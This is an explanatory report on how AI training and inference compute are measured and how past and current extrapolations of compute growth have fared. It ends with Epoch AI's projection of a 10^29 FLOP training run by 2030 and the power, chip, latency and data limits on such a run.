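# Extrapolating AI training and inference compute to 2030

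## How AI compute is measured and projected

AI compute is the computing work that goes into making and running AI models. A modern language model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters in training, by running text and other data through the model and correcting the numbers slightly after each batch. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, and developers have kept buying more compute because larger training runs have so far produced better models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *AI in 2030* that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and projects that rate forward to the end of the decade. Whether that projection is sound depends on money, chips, electricity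 and politics, and also, more than one might expect, on what the figures count.

### Operations and chips

AI compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. The number of FLOP measures how much computation a task took, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine computes. The two are easy to confuse in writing, but they differ in the same way as kilometers and kilometers per hour.

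Most of this arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for AI work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up over 60% of the world's capacity by Epoch AI's count, and Google's and Amazon's own chips supply much of the rest. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, puts its peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. An accelerator typically runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

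Both Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of models, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines to the EU's AI Act, count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer can therefore nearly double a training run's FLOP count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, without buying more chips. On a chart, this increase looks like any other growth in compute, but developers can't repeat it many times by lowering precision further.

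To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many accelerators each designer has sold, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. The difference matters most for inference, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's Jason Li built an index that includes both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in operations alone grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

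### The size of a training run

The compute of a training run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

The third number, utilization, is well below 100% because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI uses 30% to 50% for large training runs. Training usually lasts two to four months.

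A 90-day training run on 100,000 H100s would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization. xAI was the first company to reach that cluster size, in July 2024. The chips have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilization they deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 30% utilization the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

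A different route to the same quantity needs no knowledge of the hardware. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often a short word or part of one. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. Hence the rule of thumb:

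training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this rule, the run on 100,000 H100s could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 52 trillion tokens. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count in the calculation.

The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues found that the rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The hardware-based estimate is also consistent, since Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need 67 days at 40% utilization to do that much work.

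Inference skips the backward pass and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A model's inference compute therefore matches its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Epoch AI expects a typical model to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference over its lifetime.

### What the count leaves out

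Developers also use compute for research, such as trial runs, comparisons of methods and ideas that fail. This work improves later models but isn't tied to any single one, and definitions of training compute mostly exclude it. The European Commission asks developers to count compute that contributed directly to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate training text with other models. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count experiments that only informed their researchers, or the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Epoch AI uses a different boundary and records compute for fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a finished model, in a separate column.

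These boundaries matter more now than they did in 2020. Developers put a growing share of compute into the stages after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Much of this compute is technically inference, because the model has to generate its attempts. A company's total compute is broader still, covering research, training and service to users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of that total for five leading developers.

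Most of these figures are estimates by outsiders. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% even from developers, who know their own hardware. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they may be: a factor of 3 for confident ones, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). With compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals a little over two years. A decade-long trend can still be measured despite errors this large, but they make it very hard to tell whether growth slowed last year.

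### Growth rates, stocks and flows

Forecasters describe the same growth as an annual factor, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months and gains log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude per year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
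|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 98× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024× |
| 4.4× | 5.6 months | 0.64 | 1,649× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, uses a growth factor of 5× for the training compute of frontier language models, those trained with the most compute at a given date. It uses 2.5× for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The second figure covers only new capacity. Installed capacity, which includes all AI chips in existence, can grow faster or slower than new capacity does.

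According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Working backward from these figures gives the first three rows below. The last two rows assume that the capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5 times a year and that no chips are retired.

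| Year | New capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 1.7 | |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

The stock initially grows faster than the flow because it was so small before chip sales boomed in 2023, and its growth rate then gradually falls toward 2.5. Slower sales growth takes time to affect the stock. If chip sales had stopped growing after 2025, and the industry had sold another 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the stock would still have grown by two thirds.

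Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Training runs can also grow faster than the stock of AI chips for a time, because each uses only a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts. If runs grow 5× a year and the stock grows 2.3×, the rate *AI in 2030* assumes, a single run would need every AI chip in the world in just under five years. If the stock grows 3.3× a year, its average since 2022, that would take about nine years. Runs would have to stop outpacing the stock well before then, because developers also need chips to serve users and run experiments.

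### Extending the line

Extrapolating an exponential assumes that the yearly growth factor stays constant, so each year adds several times as much compute as the year before. Growth is exponential when it is proportional to the current amount. For compute, the plausible mechanism is that better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for larger training runs.

Epoch AI argues that forecasters should start from the trend, look into its causes, and depart from it only for a clear reason. This approach has merit because the trend in training compute has lasted more than 14 years, and extending it from 2020 would have come reasonably close to the largest run of 2024. People who forecast from a list of obstacles tend to forget that earlier lists also had obstacles on them, yet growth continued. The weakness of extending the trend is that growth about to level off looks much like growth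 that will continue. A long record makes a slowdown next year less likely, but it can't be used to predict when one will happen.

Two of the four factors in training compute have limits. Utilization cannot pass 100%, so raising it from 40% would multiply compute by at most 2.5, which is about seven months of growth at the current pace. Runs cannot get much longer either, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Continued growth therefore depends on more chips and faster chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, very near the observed growth in compute. The two figures cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck, but rising spending seems to account for most of the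 growth. Five more years of 3.5-fold annual growth in spending would multiply the cost of a run by about 525.

Small differences in the growth rate compound. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, and projecting with the 5× rate since 2020 instead nearly doubles the result after five years. Over the same period, the two ends of the 4× to 5× range in *AI in 2030* give results that differ by a factor of three. An error in the starting point matters less because it changes every later estimate by the same factor. At 5× a year, a threefold gap amounts to only eight months of growth, so forecasters who disagree within the usual range are disagreeing about which part of a year a given training run will happen in. If growth fell to 2.5× a year, training compute would take almost nine years to grow as much as it would in five years at 5×.

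Growth in AI compute is feasible if enough chips, power and data could exist to support it, but it is likely only if people also keep paying for it and governments allow it. Epoch AI claims that continued growth to 2030 is both feasible and likely, and calls continued investment the largest uncertainty. (Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the subject, commissioned the report, though the views in it are Epoch AI's own.) The second claim needs more support than it may seem to, because several conditions must all hold. If investment, chips, power, data and regulation each had an independent 85% chance of leaving the trend alone until 2030, the trend would survive all five with a probability of 44%. The chances are surely not independent, since investors who lose confidence also stop ordering chips and power plants. That raises the joint probability, though it still cannot exceed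 85%. Spending could also rise above the trend if AI systems took over much of AI research or earned more than investors expect.

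## Training compute since 2010 and how earlier extrapolations fared

Forecasters have been extrapolating the growth of training compute since at least 2018, so their early forecasts can now be compared with the compute developers actually used. The steepest extrapolation was too high by a factor of tens of thousands within eight years, and a cautious one was well below the actual figure. Extrapolations that assumed growth of four or five times a year did well, though partly because analysts chose those rates after seeing the later models.

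### The 3.4-month doubling

The best-known early measurement is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the compute used to train about 15 prominent systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten. Under Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

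Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends cannot show how long growth will last, and they did not extrapolate the trend to any particular year. They argued only that nobody should be confident it would stop in the short term, and thought it could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, quotes a bolder forecast from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, who told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware.

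AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Twenty doublings between October 2017 and June 2023, when Brockman's five years ended, would have multiplied that figure by a million, to 1.7 × 10²⁹. The largest model known at the time was GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast was about 8,000 times too high. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the same trend would have reached 2.7 × 10³¹. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 55,000 times less.

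OpenAI's measurement seems to have been sound. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, and its data give nearly the same doubling time, 3.7 months, over OpenAI's period. The rapid growth probably came in large part from developers catching up with hardware that already existed. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming cards in under a week, and by OpenAI's account most results before 2014 used eight GPUs or fewer. This source of growth runs out once a laboratory is using all of its company's hardware. In a 2024 study, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI tentatively offer a similar explanation, that developers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP and then needed large dedicated clusters.

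The trend line also ended with an unusual system, AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to play simulated games that generated its own training data. Few developers were willing to spend on that scale. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have implied several hundred times as much.

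### The argument that growth had to slow

Carey asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because training runs were growing much faster than chips were getting cheaper. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's cost of about $10 million, he calculated that a technology company willing to spend $20 billion would reach its limit after roughly four years, and a government willing to spend 1% of US GDP after five or six. Specialized chips that cut the price of compute another thousandfold would extend the trend by three or four years, for an upper limit of about a decade.

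*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar calculation in more detail. At Google's cloud prices, the 3.4-month doubling trend implied a $450 million training run by the end of 2021 and one costing more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027. Chip supply would run out even sooner. By the end of 2025, training a single model would require every accelerator in every data center for three years, and a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year.

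This argument is hard to fault when applied to growth of more than tenfold a year, but the trend ended long before anyone ran out of money. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, not much more than the roughly $3 million Carey estimated for AlphaGo Zero's final run. A ceiling calculation gives the latest date at which a trend can end, but the trend may end years earlier for another reason. In this case, nobody had yet decided to spend more.

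Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected the field to turn away from ever more compute, toward better algorithms and more specialized applications. They called coordinating many processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split the training of such models across many more chips than they already did. Their largest example was a model trained on 4,480 GPUs. Two and a half years later, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 running. They also estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released 14 months after their report, used about half that much.

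Their argument against growth of 11.5× a year therefore did not rule out 4× or 5×, though it applies to those rates later. If training costs start at $4.6 million in 2020 and grow at the 3.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI finds, they pass GDP in about 2032. Growth in spending would have to slow some years before then.

### Slower lines

Sevilla and colleagues revised the trend to a doubling every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022, or 4.3× a year. Before 2010, compute had doubled every 21 months, close to Moore's law. They also separated out a group of very large models, starting in late 2015 with an early version of AlphaGo. This group began with about a hundred times the compute of other systems and then grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months (2.3× a year). They thought OpenAI had overestimated the growth rate by mixing the two groups. However, the large-model trend was based on just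 16 models, which they acknowledged choosing by intuition and justifying afterward.

A forecaster in 2022 who wanted to predict frontier training compute would naturally have used the large-model trend, and the forecast would have been far too low. Extended from the start of 2022, that trend reaches 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2025, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At today's pace, frontier compute takes more than two years to grow that much.

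The most encouraging test comes from the 2024 study, for which Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. Sevilla and Roldán projected growth of 4× and 5× a year from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. For March 2023, the projections were 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023, they were 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model known when the study came out, used about 5 × 10²⁵.

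The 4× to 5× range came from data that included the models being predicted, a limitation noted in the study. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have given growth rates of 3.2× a year for notable models in general and 6.9× a year for the ten largest at any given time. By the end of 2023, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of 15. The actual outcome lies between them, but a range that wide would have included many other outcomes too.

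Grok 4 is a fairer test because xAI released it a year after the study. The table compares each line's value for July 2025 with Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Value in July 2025 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 11.5× | 2.7 × 10³¹ | 55,000 times too high |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 12 times too high |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 5× | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 times too high |
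| GPT-3, 2020 | 4× | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times too low |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.2× | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4 times too low |
| Large-model trend, 2022 | 4.3× | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 times too low |
| Large-model trend, 2022 | 2.3× | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 times too low |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the training compute record grew 4.3× a year, within the 2024 range of 4–5×. The range held up outside the data that produced it, but this is a single data point, and the uncertainty in the estimate of Grok 4's compute may be larger than the gap between the 4× and 5× trend lines. The growth rate also depends on the starting point, and is only 2.8× a year when measured from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4.

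### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Over five years, growth of 6× a year yields 7.6 times as much compute as growth of 4×. Training compute for language models as a whole grew faster, at 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024, because they started small and were catching up with the largest game-playing and vision systems. The largest language models caught up around the time of GPT-3, and their growth then slowed to about 5× a year. For frontier models of every kind, the 2024 study found that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year excluding the two largest AlphaGo systems or 3.3× including them.

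The world's computing capacity has grown more slowly. Epoch AI reports growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. It describes this as growth in total capacity but fits the trend to the chips sold each quarter, which are new capacity. This makes little difference here, because the installed stock grew by about 3.4× a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

However, this average overstates recent growth, because new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. The two findings agree, since one sixfold year followed by two years at 2.5× averages out to 3.3× a year.

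Nvidia's sales grew unusually fast in 2023, from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales records. The number of chips sold grew only 2.7-fold. The rest of the increase came from the switch to the H100, which counts as about three of the A100s it replaced. Extrapolating 3.3× growth in effect assumes that a year like 2023 will recur every three years.

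Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since then, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips suggest the opposite. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

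*AI in 2030* assumes that the world's stock of computing power grows 2.3× a year, an older estimate that Epoch AI calculated from Nvidia chips alone, going back to 2019. It counts all the chips in use instead of each quarter's sales. A stock responds slowly to a boom in sales, so total computing power in that series grew by only two thirds in 2023, when new sales grew sixfold, and then by a factor of 2.7 in 2024. The series also stops at the end of 2024, before Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips made up much of the total. The 2.3× figure is therefore out of date for 2024 and 2025, but it is close to the 2.5× at which new capacity now grows, and may turn out to be a reasonable guess for the late 2020s.

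### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, developers each year used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter. The three factors multiply to 3.65, less than the measured annual growth of 4.17 times, because many models lack data for at least one factor. Utilization rose perhaps 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

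The third of compute growth that came from longer runs is the least likely to continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions. If runs start at three months and lengthen by 1.4 to 1.5 times a year, they will last a year within three to four years, so this source of growth could be used up before 2030. Training compute that had been growing 5× a year would then grow about 3.5×, unless developers added chips faster than before. They might well do so by building larger clusters or by spreading a run across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Either way, growth over the next few years will have to depend more on buying chips than it did over the past few.

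### How good the data are

The compute estimates for older models are fairly good. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute by counting operations and again from GPU time, and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. For a system that searched automatically for better network designs, the two methods gave 22 and 31. Some estimates involved more guesswork. Google trained the production version of its translation model on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the published version, but in one pass instead of ten, so it used between 10 and 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied the published version's compute by the geometric mean of that range, about 32.

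Both methods need figures that developers of closed models now rarely publish, either parameters and tokens or chips and training time. Even for 2023, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. Its dataset covers only publicly known models and records them some time after training ends. It also treats a model and its later post-trained versions as one entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, count once. As reinforcement learning grows, this count misses more and more of the compute that developers use.

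Chip sales are much easier to estimate than training compute, because the companies that sell the chips publish their revenue. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported data center revenue and divides it among products according to their prices. It estimates that Nvidia sold 551,000 H100-family chips in one quarter of early 2024, with a range of 467,000 to 647,000. The figures for Amazon's chips are rougher, and Epoch AI enters the same number for each of the first three quarters of 2024. But an error of 15% or 20% is much smaller than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows even for its confident estimates of training compute, so the slowdown in new chip capacity since 2023 is much better established than the claim that training compute is still growing 5× a year.

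Evidence on the largest runs has been especially thin since early 2025. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July and was still the largest known run in an Epoch AI overview with data through the end of 2025. xAI trained both models and has talked more openly about its clusters than its rivals have, so these records may reflect disclosure as much as compute. If the trend lines from GPT-3 still hold, the largest run at the end of 2026 should be between 2.5 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, or 5 to 20 times Grok 4. The largest known data center has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If its owner used the entire site to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilization, the run would use about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within that range.

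## Epoch AI's projection of a 10^29 FLOP training run by 2030

The best-known projection for 2030 comes from two linked Epoch AI studies. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined technical feasibility and concluded that a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. *AI in 2030*, published a year later, estimated what is likely to happen and projected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. The increase in training compute from GPT-4 to either run would be roughly as large as the increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4.

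Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. If training compute keeps growing at 4.1× a year, a run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To test whether the trend could continue that long, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow in 2030: electric power, chip manufacturing, latency (delays that extra chips cannot remove) and data. It gave these estimates as 80% intervals and assumed that runs last two to nine months. It did not assess whether anyone would pay for such a run.

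### Power

The power a training run needs depends on how many chips are working at once. An H100 draws about 700 watts, but Epoch AI counted 1,700 watts per chip to include the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. That comes to 27 megawatts for the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, and using 8-bit numbers to double that. It also expected runs to last three times as long, so the same work would need a third as many chips at once. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would grow only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts (GW). At the time of the projection, all US data centers together drew a little over 20 GW on average.

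Companies were already discussing single campuses of 1 to 5 GW, which would allow training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But a 5 GW campus would take more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and in 100 days it would reach only 7 × 10²⁸.

A developer could get more power by spreading the run over many sites. US data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary computing, growing 8% a year, would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 GW. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rates, because the capacity left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year, only about 12 GW would remain for AI, and at 20% about 60 GW would. Epoch AI's interval is therefore wide, from 2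 to 45 GW, or 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Grid delays, not money, would be the obstacle to supplying enough power. By 2030, powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves, and builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years. But transmission lines take about ten years, and connecting a new plant to the grid was taking about five. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, which is cautious if developers are willing to build their own plants.

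### Chips

A six-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16 million H100s running at 40% utilization in 8-bit precision. If a single developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be close to 100 million H100s for the developer to have enough. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to that memory, constrained chip supply more than making the processors did. Two million H100s would take up only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, had on the relevant process. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts of growth in memory supply ranged from 45% to 60% a year. Epoch AI modeled chip production growing 30% to 100% a year and performance per chip growing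 44% a year. In the median case, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The interval runs from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Most of that spread comes from the range of production growth rates, since annual production after six years would be 13 times as high with 100% growth as with 30%.

Multiplying the assumed gains in output and speed gives growth in new capacity of 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of 2.5× a year since 2024, which is in the upper half of that range.

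### The latency limit

More chips can make each step of training faster, but only up to a point. Because training updates the parameters after each batch of data, the next batch cannot start until the last has finished. Extra chips allow bigger batches. Beyond a critical batch size, however, additional examples add little to each update, and a larger training set has to mean more batches in a row. The shortest possible run is then

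T = t × L × D / B

where *t* is the minimum time a batch spends on each layer of the model, *L* the number of layers, *D* the number of training tokens and *B* the tokens in a batch.

The time per layer comes from hardware measurements. A layer performs four matrix multiplications in sequence, and training passes through it twice, forward and backward, which makes eight. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, and the chips in an eight-chip server need another 9.2 microseconds to combine their results. That adds up to at least 13.7 microseconds per multiplication, or about 110 microseconds per layer.

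Layers and data both grow with the model. Epoch AI took the number of layers to be 0.088 × N^0.27, where *N* is the number of parameters. For data it used the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, under which 20 tokens per parameter make the best use of a given amount of compute. The batch size was 60 million tokens, which is rumored to be GPT-4's. Putting these into the formula gives

T = 1.76 × t × N^1.27 / B

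If *T* is nine months, the largest possible model has about 700 trillion parameters (N). Training it on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N², or 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Such a model has about 900 layers, so each batch takes a tenth of a second. The 14 quadrillion training tokens make about 230 million batches. Processing these one after another takes about nine months, which matches *T*.

A real run of this size would use far more than eight chips per multiplication, and signals between servers are slower. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI put the delay at 50 microseconds per multiplication, or 400 microseconds per layer. That lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, since the ceiling falls more than proportionally as the delay grows. Shortening the run lowers it similarly. By the same formula, a three-month run, which is closer to current practice, could reach only a little over 10³⁰ FLOP.

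The final interval for the latency limit is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, under the speculative assumption that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of model size. Larger servers would also raise the limit, and Nvidia has since moved in that direction with Blackwell racks that join 72 chips. Latency should not prevent a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, but it could become a constraint within a few years after such a run.

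### Training across several sites

Distance also adds delay when several data centers share a training run, because each processes part of every batch and they must exchange parameter updates before starting the next one. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber joining the main US data center regions. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber, and each exchange requires two trips, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far above the other limits.

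Bandwidth matters more. The sites have to send a correction for every parameter, which for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes five seconds over a single modern switch carrying 51.2 terabits per second. At that rate, a 300-day run could reach only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest feasible run is proportional to the bandwidth, so developers can raise this limit by laying more fiber and installing more switches. Epoch AI expected 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second between sites by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic carries 200 terabits per second and cost $165 million. Twenty such cables would provide 4,000 terabits per second for $3.3 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of the chips, although cables on land may well be priced differently.

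Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning could make distributed training easier, because separate sites can generate a model's attempts at tasks with little coordination.

### Whether the data will run out

Data is the most uncertain of the four limits. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run on *D* tokens uses 0.3 × D² FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. That would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The study's headline run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, so text alone would not be enough.

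Images and video make up the difference. The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI counted each image or second as equal to 22 text tokens, which adds over 400 trillion tokens. That conversion rate is a guess, and Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible. The published model Chameleon-34B uses 1,024 tokens for an image. Epoch AI also found little research on whether learning from images and video improves a model's work with text. With uncertainty about quality and repetition included, Epoch AI estimates the stock at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

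Epoch AI left out synthetic data, text that models write for training other models, but did estimate how much compute it would take. If a developer uses one model to write the training data for another that gets ten times as much training compute, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters (the square root of ten). Training it on a token therefore takes about 19 FLOP for every parameter of the old model. The old model uses 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token, but to match the quality of a model trained with ten times the compute, it has to reason step by step, which raises this to 20 FLOP. Generating the data thus takes about as much compute as training on it, and the total doubles. If compute grows 4× a year, needing twice as much delays the run by six months. The method may not work at that scale, because quality may stop improving when nobody can check the outputs reliably.

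By 2025 developers were relying much more on synthetic data. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems for its reasoning training, from which it generated trillions of tokens. Epoch AI therefore considers a shortage of human text likely but manageable. Its publications differ on the timing. *AI in 2030* projects that public text could run out before 2027, while Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, projects that it will last until at least 2027. Datasets have grown 2.7× a year, and the largest that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 contained about 40 trillion tokens. If that growth continues, a single training run would use 500 trillion tokens by late 2027.

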